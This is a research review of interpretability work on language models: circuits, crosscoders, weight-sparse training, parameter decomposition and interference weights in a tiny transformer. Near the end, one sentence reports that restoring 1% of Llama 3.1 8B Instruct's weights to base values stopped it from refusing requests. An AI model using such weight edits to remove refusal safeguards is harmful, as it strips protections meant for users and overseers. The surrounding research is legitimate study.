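$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\Vert\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\big) < \tau$$

KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. Removed connections carry activations from a version of the text without the repetition.

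Different frequency groups produced different circuits. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were consistently bigger. In Pythia-410m, for instance, they kept 4.9% of all connections, compared with 4.1% for the most common tokens. But connections found only with one group also helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups confirmed that the activations were interchangeable. The bigger circuits are therefore not evidence of special machinery for rare tokens. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization".

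Redundancy explains how this can happen. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and either one is enough. The search removes whichever connection it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the other because it has become essential. A small change in the data can reverse which one is kept, giving two circuits with no connection in common even though the model is the same. Repeated runs within one frequency group did produce different circuits that performed the same computation.

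All these comparisons were within a single model, so they don't measure how much two seeds differ. They do show that finding different circuits in two seeds is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Before concluding that they do, researchers should repeat the search within each seed to see how much the circuits vary there. They should also test each circuit on inputs other than those used to find it. The result also depends on how the circuit is tested. When Makou and colleagues restored every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected connections, the circuits looked much more accurate and the effect was no longer visible.

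### Features that seem to belong to one model

Researchers can train one dictionary for both models instead of training two and matching them afterwards. A crosscoder does this by giving each feature a single activation $f_j$ and a separate decoder direction for each model. If a feature's decoder has zero length in one model, the feature seems to exist only in the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version Google had trained further for chat, and found that many such features are artefacts of the training penalty.

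The usual crosscoder keeps its features sparse by adding a penalty to the loss for each one, in proportion to

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

The penalty on decoder length can erase a weak but real feature from one model. Suppose a feature always has activation 1, and its true size is 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. For a true size $c$, decoder length $u$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, the loss is $(c-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is lowest at $u = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the decoder length is 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the base model, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

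The penalty also doesn't favor representing a shared concept with a single shared feature. One feature with a decoder of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of $1 + 1$, the same as two features that fire together, one for each model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1, in which one feature appeared exclusive to the base model and the other to the chat model.

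To detect both errors, they scaled each chat-only feature to fit the activations of each model as well as possible and compared the two scaling factors. The common terms cancel, leaving

$$\nu_j = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x)}$$

where $h$ is the model's activation vector on text $x$. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Overlap with other features can raise the ratio slightly even for a truly chat-specific feature. By applying the same test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed, Minder and colleagues could tell duplicated features from erased ones. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed.

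BatchTopK, another way of enforcing sparsity, largely fixed the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text, so two copies of a concept take two places instead of one, and it doesn't directly penalise the length of a decoder. Most of the chat-only features in this version passed the test.

The researchers checked the result by adding features to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on them. Among the 3,176 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the largest differences in decoder length, the half with the larger differences closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response, while the other half closed only 6%. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking by decoder length did not identify the more important half, but a ranking based on the ratios did.

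A crosscoder could also compare two seeds, since its separate decoders allow for different coordinates. But if the penalty set a feature's decoder to zero in one seed, its logit weights there would all be zero, and the two models would appear to differ on every token the feature promotes in the other seed.

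## November 2025 to 2026: sparse training and decomposed parameters

Researchers can compare seeds, count how often features fire together or remove weights one at a time to separate real structure from spurious patterns in a trained model's weights. Two research programmes try to avoid the need for this. One trains transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. The other keeps an ordinary model but divides its parameters into new units, which might fit the computation better than neurons, attention heads or dictionary features.

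### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually lowered the share. They also applied this to biases and token embeddings. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

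Sparse training should prevent most interference from arising. In an ordinary model, a neuron writes to every coordinate of the residual stream and later neurons read from every coordinate, so almost no virtual weight is exactly zero. Suppose instead that the stream has 2,000 coordinates and that each neuron writes to two of them and reads from two. If the coordinates were chosen at random, the earlier neuron would write to a coordinate that the later one reads in about 0.2% of pairs, and the other 99.8% of virtual weights between neurons would be exactly zero. Training doesn't choose coordinates at random, but a neuron using so few of them has far fewer accidental connections.

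### Finding the circuit for a task

A sparse model still contains far more connections than any one behaviour needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and the places where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes.

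Each node $i$ has a learned number $\tau_i$. If it is positive, the node keeps its activation $x_i$. Otherwise the node stays fixed at $\bar x_i$, its average over the training text:

$$x_i \;\to\; H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \big(1 - H(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar x_i$$

$H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Its slope is not useful for training, so the researchers substituted the slope of a smooth curve when they trained the $\tau_i$ to lower both the task loss and the size of the circuit. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. At the same pretraining loss, circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense one. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the model badly damaged performance on the task.

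One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think one could have found this circuit from the weights, without examples of the task.

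The researchers are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of the description add another 1,217. But the description did predict that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat, and the complete, unpruned model made this mistake.

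Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well when the total number of parameters was fixed. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect to train frontier models this way.

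As a preliminary alternative, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learn maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They suggest that such pairs could help researchers study interference weights in dense models.

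### Drori's tests of the pruned circuits

Drori repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* summarises the result as circuits that were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model. An unfaithful circuit can do a task without showing how the whole model does it. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models beat the dense one.

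The most worrying test used a nonsensical task. Normally, the model reads a clause about a named person and should continue with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of over 95%. The ordinary task took about 10 nodes, so circuit size carries some information, but the search can evidently assemble a mechanism that the model had no reason to learn.

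Pruned circuits for sensible tasks also behaved differently from the full model. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the person's name. After pruning, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining channels were nearly inactive on all tokens except names. In another circuit, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names, with the opposite sign, after pruning removed its neighbours.

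Drori then tested whether pruned circuits generalise as the model does. In each prompt, one person does something and a second person addresses them, and the next pronoun should match the first person. The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model chose correctly for 89% of these prompts and for 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut alone. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender.

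Layer normalisation may be part of the explanation. A circuit with few nodes writes a smaller vector to the residual stream, and the normalisation scales it up, so a small contribution to the right token's logit becomes a large one. Holding the normalisation at its values in the full model made the circuits much larger, and doing so improved generalisation in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller.

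These results don't directly refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues described. Drori set removed activations to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that replacing them with averages would have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. Their bracket prediction is better evidence than a low task loss, because they checked it on the unpruned model. It isn't conclusive, because dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so long lists may just be hard for small models.

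Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful. The criticism strengthens the warning from Makou and colleagues about comparing circuits between seeds, because repeated searches of one model found circuits that differed even in their behavior. The main experiments of Gao and colleagues compare sparse models with dense ones and with sparse models of other sizes, and don't establish whether a second sparse model would learn the same nine edges for closing a string.

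### Making the virtual weights sparse

Gao and colleagues restrict the parameters, and zeros among the virtual weights follow indirectly. In *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori had earlier restricted the virtual weights themselves. The model is an ordinary one, Pythia-70m, and the sparsity applies to the dictionaries that stand in for its layers. If $F_u$ holds the activations of the features in an earlier dictionary $u$, the activations in a later dictionary $d$ are

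$$F_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_u (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\,F_u\Big)$$

$V_{ud}$ is the table of virtual weights and $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function. The mask $M_{ud}$ contains only zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Each connection kept adds a penalty, so training should remove even a large weight if its two features never fire together.

The masked network could reconstruct the model's activations using a different computation from the model's. To discourage this, Drori also ran the dictionaries on the model's real activations and trained the two versions to agree. The masked version still uses the original model's attention patterns.

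Reconstruction improved as Drori allowed more connections. In the run chosen for closer study, a typical feature had about 100 connections, and many features and connections made sense. But many features stopped firing during training, and Drori doubted that the result was more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries. The choice of features also limits how sparse the connections can be. If the earlier dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that depends on "animal" has to connect to all three. The experiments didn't vary the random seed, so they don't show whether the same connections would survive with a different one.

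### The case against neurons, heads and features

The animal example suggests that the units may be wrong. A dictionary feature describes only the result of a computation, and a transcoder may use a different computation to produce the same output as the layer it replaces.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders to replace all the MLP layers of a four-layer language model while preserving its final output. In the best case, where each transcoder read the original model's activations, the loss rose by 0.18. When each read a residual stream that already contained the other transcoders' errors, the loss of models trained this way rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that such transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each layer.

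Attention heads can also be poor units of analysis. One head in the model's second layer attends mainly to the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the layer's query matrix and one piece of its key matrix that produce much of this behaviour across all of these heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces changed little. Examining one head at a time would have divided this single mechanism among several units.

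Both pieces come from parameter decomposition, which looks for mechanisms in the weights. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. It represents a network as a sum of components, each as large as the network itself, and uses only the components with the highest attributions on each batch of examples. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, is cheaper because it divides each weight matrix into much simpler pieces:

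$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Piece $c$ responds to input in the direction $v_c$ and writes in the direction $u_c$. Each piece has the same form as the patterns in Olah's 2023 sketch of weight superposition, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and $\Delta$ always add up to the original matrix. Christensen and Riggs extended the method to small transformers, including one layer of GPT-2 small, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). Bushnaq and colleagues then applied a revised version to a whole language model with 67 million parameters.

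### Which pieces matter on an input

Besides adding up to the original weights, the pieces should be simple, and the model should need only a few of them on any input. To find those few, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network that reads the model's activations and gives each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position. They then run the model with piece $c$ multiplied by

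$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training penalises high importances, and it also penalises any difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's. If the model needs a piece, random changes to it damage the predictions, and its importance has to rise.

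Pruning can remove pieces whose effects cancel, and randomizing their strengths prevents this. Suppose one piece raises a token's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both has no effect on that logit, so both would seem unnecessary if they were only ever removed together. With independent random strengths, the logit varies with a standard deviation of about 1.2. This changes the predictions, so both pieces have to count as important.

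Random changes can still miss rare, damaging combinations. Suppose there are 100 supposedly unimportant pieces, and half raise a logit by 0.1 each while the other half lower it by the same amount. Setting their strengths at random changes the logit with a standard deviation of about 0.3, but removing only the pieces that lower it raises it by 5. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for the values of $r_c$ that do the most harm.

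Bushnaq and colleagues point out that requiring a decomposition to resist this search completely would be too strict, because the search can add up random interference from circuits that the input doesn't use. They have no firm rule for how much resistance is enough. Their own decomposition has limited resistance. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search and 40 nats after 320 steps.

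Simplicity requires its own penalty because a single piece can do two unrelated jobs, such as one when its input is positive and another when it is negative, much as two opposite features can share one parameter. If each job matters at 100 positions, the count of important positions is 200 whether one piece does both jobs or two pieces do one each. The new penalty multiplies each piece's count $n$ by $\log_2(1+n)$. For fully important pieces, the total is then about 1,530 for the combined piece and 1,332 for the two separate ones, so the penalty favors splitting them. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs of such double roles in some decompositions.

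### What the decomposition recovered

The finished decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs 205 at an average position. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training compute, so the important pieces leave out much of what it learned later. The loss rose by similar amounts in the settings where the transcoders had done poorly. But the best transcoders did better than the decomposition when the researchers trained and tested them in the same setting.

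Enlarging the decomposition did not produce narrower pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased its capacity eightfold, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. When they enlarged a transcoder dictionary from about 4,000 features to 32,000, 57% of the smaller dictionary's features had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for the decompositions.

Bushnaq and colleagues also changed a logit weight by hand. They took a piece that was important mainly where the model predicts emoticons and added the unembedding vector for the token "o" to the piece's output direction $u_c$, which directly raises its logit weight for "o". The edit made "o" more likely after the piece was active, but it also had unwanted effects elsewhere, and a standard fine-tuning method performed better. They say they chose this example because the model seemed to have only a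 few pieces devoted to emoticons.

### Interference between the new units

Better units don't remove the residual stream between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which prunes the virtual weights of an ordinary trained transformer, remarks that virtual weights between parameter components should contain similar interference. The algebra supports this. If an earlier piece $c$ writes to the stream and a later piece $d$ reads from it, their product is

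$$(u_d v_d^\top)(u_c v_c^\top) = (v_d \cdot u_c)\;u_d v_c^\top$$

and $v_d \cdot u_c$ is a virtual weight. With far more pieces than the stream's 768 dimensions, some of these weights will be large by chance, as they are between transcoder features.

Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing how strongly a piece responds to an input from whether it is necessary there. Because of superposition, they expect many more pieces to respond than are necessary. At a position with 205 important pieces, their importance scores narrow the search from some 50 million pairs in the model to at most about 21,000. But two pieces can both be necessary while the connection between them does nothing useful, so someone still has to sort the connections. The decomposition also leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices, so it doesn't sort the direct weights from input tokens to logits.

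### Two decompositions of one model

Bushnaq and colleagues compared different seeds of the decomposition but kept the language model the same. For each unit in one decomposition, they found the most similar unit in the other, then averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Output directions $u_c$ | 0.48 |
| Input directions $v_c$ | 0.52 |
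| Whole pieces $u_c v_c^\top$ | 0.28 |
| Whole pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

Whole pieces score lower than their directions because the similarity of two pieces is the product of their input and output similarities. For a pair with the average values, that would be 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25. The pieces match far better than chance, but two runs on the same weights don't recover the same set of mechanisms. Transcoders trained layer by layer are much more consistent.

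Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the 0.28 agreement between runs matters. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement. But the low agreement seriously limits comparisons between two language models. Even if the models had identical mechanisms and perfectly aligned residual streams, their separate decompositions would probably match no better than this.

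## 2026: interference weights measured in a trained language model

Two decompositions of one model can disagree about its units, so it is hard to tell which connections between those units are real. The direct weights from input tokens to logits avoid this problem because the vocabulary fixes both the inputs and the outputs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic calculated all of these weights for one small transformer, along with the weights between its other parts. The transformer predicts ordinary text, and its correct weights are unknown, unlike those of the 2025 toy model, which had an artificial task. The researchers therefore judged each weight by how removing it changes the predictions.

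### 331 million weights from 2.9 million parameters

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context window is 1,024 tokens. About 2.1 million of its 2.9 million parameters are in the embedding and unembedding. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on 98 million tokens from Common Corpus, an openly licensed text collection, in documents labelled as English or computer code. Its loss on held-out text was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among all 4,096 tokens. The training loss was still falling when they stopped.

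They left out layer normalisation and bias terms, so the logit weights need no approximation.

The neurons would still have been hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so they add the missing part back to the logits at each token. The expanded model then gives exactly the same predictions as the original.

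Each input to the expanded model consists of one token and one position, out of a combined list of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. The virtual weights then form six families:

| Family | What a weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | Direct effect of an input token or position on a candidate next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens to features | Direct effect of an input token or position on a feature | 21.0 million |
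| Features to logits | Effect of a feature on a candidate next token | 16.8 million |
| Attention to logits | Effect on a candidate next token when a head attends to an input | 83.9 million |
| Attention to features | Effect on a feature when a head attends to an input | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores | How strongly one input makes a head attend to another | 104.9 million |

The three attention families are large because each head has its own table. Together, all six families contain about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the transformer's parameter count.

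### Finishing the word ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes some academic titles in capitals, and the model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The logit for "E" is the sum of a direct contribution from the current token and position, a contribution from attention, and one from the MLP layer.

The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP layer to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three.

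The largest direct weight from the token "IN", ignoring its position, is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. If training could have set that weight independently of the others, nothing in the data would have pushed it to be large, so Turner, Wu and Batson see it as a product of weight superposition. To their knowledge, nobody had previously demonstrated such a weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

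Looking at the weights isn't enough to tell real structure from interference. ACETYLCHOLINATION is not a word, so the MLP layer's high score for "ATION" also seems wrong here, but the same two tokens complete EXAMINATION and COMBINATION. A weight that gives the wrong result in one word may help in others, so one has to measure its effect over a lot of text.

### Effectiveness

Each weight gets two scores. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the predictions, good or bad, and helpfulness is its effect on the loss. For the three families that end at the logits, both scores have short formulas.

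Let $w$ be the weight and $s$ the activation of its source, so that the weight adds $sw$ to the target token's logit. If the source is an input token, $s$ is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. For a feature it is the feature's activation, and for an attention path it is the head's total attention to the source token. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the target with the weight in place. Removing the weight multiplies the target's term in the softmax by $e^{-sw}$, which changes the sum of all the terms by the factor

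$$r = 1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})$$

The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight is then

$$\text{KL} = p\,sw + \log r \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, s^2 w^2\, p(1-p)$$

where the last step expands $\log r$ and keeps terms up to the second power of $sw$. Averaging over the text gives

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p(1-p)\big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the target is very unlikely, so a large weight to such a token gets a low score. This formalises the suggestion from 2023 that a feature's effect on a token may not matter to the model's output if other paths have already made that token implausible. The average doesn't contain $w$, so a single pass over the text can collect it for every pair of source and target. The researchers used about 537 million tokens.

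The other three families need more work, because their weights reach the logits only through a feature or an attention head. For a weight into a feature, the researchers recalculate the feature's activation without the weight, including whether it still passes its threshold. They square the change $\Delta f$ and multiply it by the variance of the feature's logit weights $v$ under the model's current token probabilities:

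$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta f^2\; \text{Var}_p(v)\big]$$

This method credits a negative weight that keeps a feature silent, whereas the co-activation scores of March 2025 would give it zero. When the weight contributes to an attention score, removing it moves attention from one position to all the others. The effect depends on how much the content the head copies from that position differs from the average over all positions, so even a large weight has no effect if the two are the same.

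Despite these changes, effectiveness closely tracks a version of the earlier ERA score, and Turner, Wu and Batson advise readers not to attach much importance to the switch.

### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed, which is the second of the two definitions of interference given by Olah and colleagues. If the target is not the next token, removing the weight changes the loss by $\log r$. If it is the next token, the target's own logit also drops by $sw$, which adds $sw$ to the loss. So

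$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(\text{target comes next})\Big]$$

Suppose that $sw$ is 2 and the model gives the target a probability of 0.001. Then $1 - e^{-2}$ is about 0.865, and $\log(1 - 0.000865)$ is about −0.00087. The weight raises the loss by about 0.00087 nats each time the target does not follow, and lowers it by nearly 2 nats each time it does. The weight therefore lowers the average loss only if the target follows more than $0.000865/2$, or about 0.043%, of the time.

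Three cases show that we can learn little from a weight's size. In each case, the source has an activation of 1 and the scores are for a single use.

| Weight | Probability of the target | Effectiveness | Cost when the target does not follow | Share of the time it must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.090 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.00087 | 0.043% |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.0000010 | 0.00002% |

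The largest weight has by far the smallest effect. The direct weight from "IN" to "utions" belongs with the last row. "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight worsens the model's predictions every time "IN" appears, but only very slightly, because other paths make "utions" very unlikely.

The two formulas are closely related. Suppose the target follows in a share $q$ of the cases in which the source has activation $s$ and the model gives the target probability $p$. The average change in loss over those cases is

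$$\log r + q\,sw = \text{KL} + (q - p)\,sw$$

KL is never negative, so a positive weight can do harm only where the model overestimates its target. If training could adjust that weight independently, it would lower the weight until overestimates and underestimates balanced out across the text. The last term would then average zero, and removing the weight could not improve the loss. A harmful logit weight is therefore a sign that something stopped training from adjusting it independently. Possible causes include the narrow residual stream and stopping training early.

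Helpfulness measurements are noisy because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. For the sampled weights, the change in loss is typically positive on some batches of 16,384 tokens and negative on others, even when the overall average is clearly positive. For many weights, the researchers needed up to a billion tokens to determine the sign of the average. In the families that don't end at the logits, each weight also requires a separate, compute-intensive calculation, so they measured helpfulness only for selected or sampled weights.

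### When the largest weights are useful

The weight from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the best weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and raises "E" to second place. "T" ranks first, and it does follow "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top weights also go to pronounceable, capitalised continuations.

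For a feature that responds to Chinese text, sorting the logit weights by effectiveness is unnecessary because it gives nearly the same list as sorting them by size. The largest weights go to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. The strongest negative weights go to tokens in Latin script, such as "European". The largest logit weights of the Arabic feature in 2023 also had an obvious purpose.

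Another feature responds mostly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest logit weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These weights have little effect, and that effect is harmful. If this feature had been the example in 2023, its largest logit weights would have suggested the wrong language. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but the remaining effective weights are still a mix of harmful and helpful ones.

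Weights into a feature can mislead in a different way. One feature fires strongly only on newlines, mostly within repeated declarations in languages such as Java. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, so a reader who ranked the weights by size would conclude that the feature tracks position. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens.

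But positions also reach the feature through attention, and this input nearly cancels the direct one. Across 271 texts, when one rose, the other fell by almost as much, and together they never supplied more than about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. The useful signal comes from attention to code tokens such as "public". Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this signal, but negative direct weights mean that other whitespace needs more of it, so the feature fires strongly only on newlines. The whitespace and newline weights are the most effective and the most helpful.

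This result may be partly due to averaging. Both scores are averages over every token of text, and any one position occurs only once in 1,024 tokens. A thousand position weights that together describe a single gradual trend would each get a low score, even if the trend as a whole mattered.

### Helpful and harmful weights across the model

To find out whether these examples are typical, Turner, Wu and Batson sampled 1,111 weights from the six families and measured the helpfulness of each over a billion tokens. They sampled the top of the effectiveness ranking much more densely than the bottom, because the most effective weights are rare.

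The least effective weights necessarily had a helpfulness close to zero. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful ones. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Sorting the weights by size instead gave a clear gap in only some families.

This is unsurprising given how the two formulas are related. A highly effective weight does harm only if the model overestimates a plausible token often enough to outweigh the KL term, and training corrects that kind of error first. An error about an implausible token barely affects the loss, so it can persist.

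The researchers then removed weights together, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The last column below converts the rise in loss into the fall in the geometric average probability of the right token.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 | 1.1% |
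| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 | 6.8% |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. So most of the 331 million weights are close to useless, and a score computed in one pass over the text can identify them. But after removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many weights as the transformer has parameters, the model predicts much worse.

### Too many helpful weights

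The researchers hope to remove the interference and be left with a model sparse enough to interpret. A perfect filter would keep only helpful weights, so the number of helpful weights roughly limits how sparse the model can become. Measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights was impractical, so the researchers estimated this number from a random sample of 7,765 weights.

In that sample, 47.6% of the weights had a positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect at all, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative average. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of the sign, but tens of percent of the weights, or tens of millions in a one-layer model, have a negative average whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The total harm was small, since the negative values in the sample added up to only about 8% of the positive ones.

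A weight can be reliably helpful but contribute very little. The model's total advantage over guessing is 4.94 nats, which would be about 0.000000015 nats per weight if divided equally. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore also estimate that 2.43% of the weights are enough to keep 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% are enough to keep 99%.

The first figure is less encouraging than it seems, because it corresponds to about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the transformer has parameters. If the effects were additive, losing a tenth of the model's 4.94 nats would raise the loss by about 0.49 nats and cut the probability of the right token by nearly 40%. Keeping 99% would raise the loss by about 0.05 nats at a density of 13.6%, close to the 0.07 nats that pruning by effectiveness added at 15%. This agreement supports the researchers' view that a better score wouldn't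 make the model much sparser.

### Why the researchers blame the units

Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the problem comes from using tokens and features as units. They suggest that the model may group tokens by language or part of speech, and that its computations would look simpler in terms of those groups. For example, tokens that end words lead to tokens that begin new ones.

Suppose 500 tokens can end a word and 500 can begin one. The rule that a new word follows the end of the last one then appears as 250,000 token-to-logit weights. Each weight helps a little, so a filter that keeps helpful weights keeps them all. With one unit for "a word has just ended" and another for "a new word begins", the same rule needs only 1,001 weights: 500 into the first unit, one between the two units, and 500 out of the second.

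The size of the factors also suggests that the virtual weights contain a lot of repetition. The 21 million weights from tokens and positions to logits all pass through 256 dimensions, so they depend on only about 2.4 million numbers and can't be 21 million independent facts about language. But a compact description isn't necessarily one that people can understand, and the researchers did not find the better units they propose. Predicting text may also require a very large number of weak associations, whatever units are used.

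Their transcoder contains several features that respond to unrelated things, and each of the four attention heads probably does more than one job. Changing the units would not remove all interference, even if the new units were the parameter components from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The researchers hope their scores will help people recognise good units once someone finds them, because nearly all the weights between such units should turn out to be useless or harmful.

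### One weight at a time

Helpfulness measures the effect of removing a single weight while everything else stays the same. Arora and colleagues criticised the 2025 toy experiment for ignoring interactions between weights, and the same criticism applies here. For the newline feature, for example, removing a position's direct weight leaves nothing to cancel the matching input through attention, so each of the two can appear important even though together they have almost no effect.

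The pruning experiment removes weights together, but it ranks them by effectiveness. Removing the harmful weights as a group improved predictions in Arora and colleagues' toy network, but nobody has yet done the same in this model. Arora and colleagues also applied their learned ranking to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where restoring 1% of the weights to their values in the base model was enough to stop it from refusing requests, while its other abilities remained. Learning such a ranking for the tiny transformer would test whether it needs as many weights as the single-weight estimates suggest.

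Even an accurate ranking wouldn't directly provide a way to repair the transformer. The transformer has no separate parameter for the weight from "IN" to "utions", so one can delete that weight only in the expanded model.

### Where the formulas can go wrong

The quadratic approximation in the effectiveness score is accurate only when $sw$ is small. In the worked case with $sw = 2$ and $p = 0.001$, it gives 0.0020 nats, but the exact divergence is 0.0011. For strong suppression, the approximation is too low, and the error is much larger. If a weight lowers a token's logit by 8 and leaves it with a probability of one in a million, the approximation uses that low probability and gives 0.00003 nats. Without the weight, the token would have a probability of about 0.3%, and the exact divergence is 0.003 nats, over 90 times the estimate.

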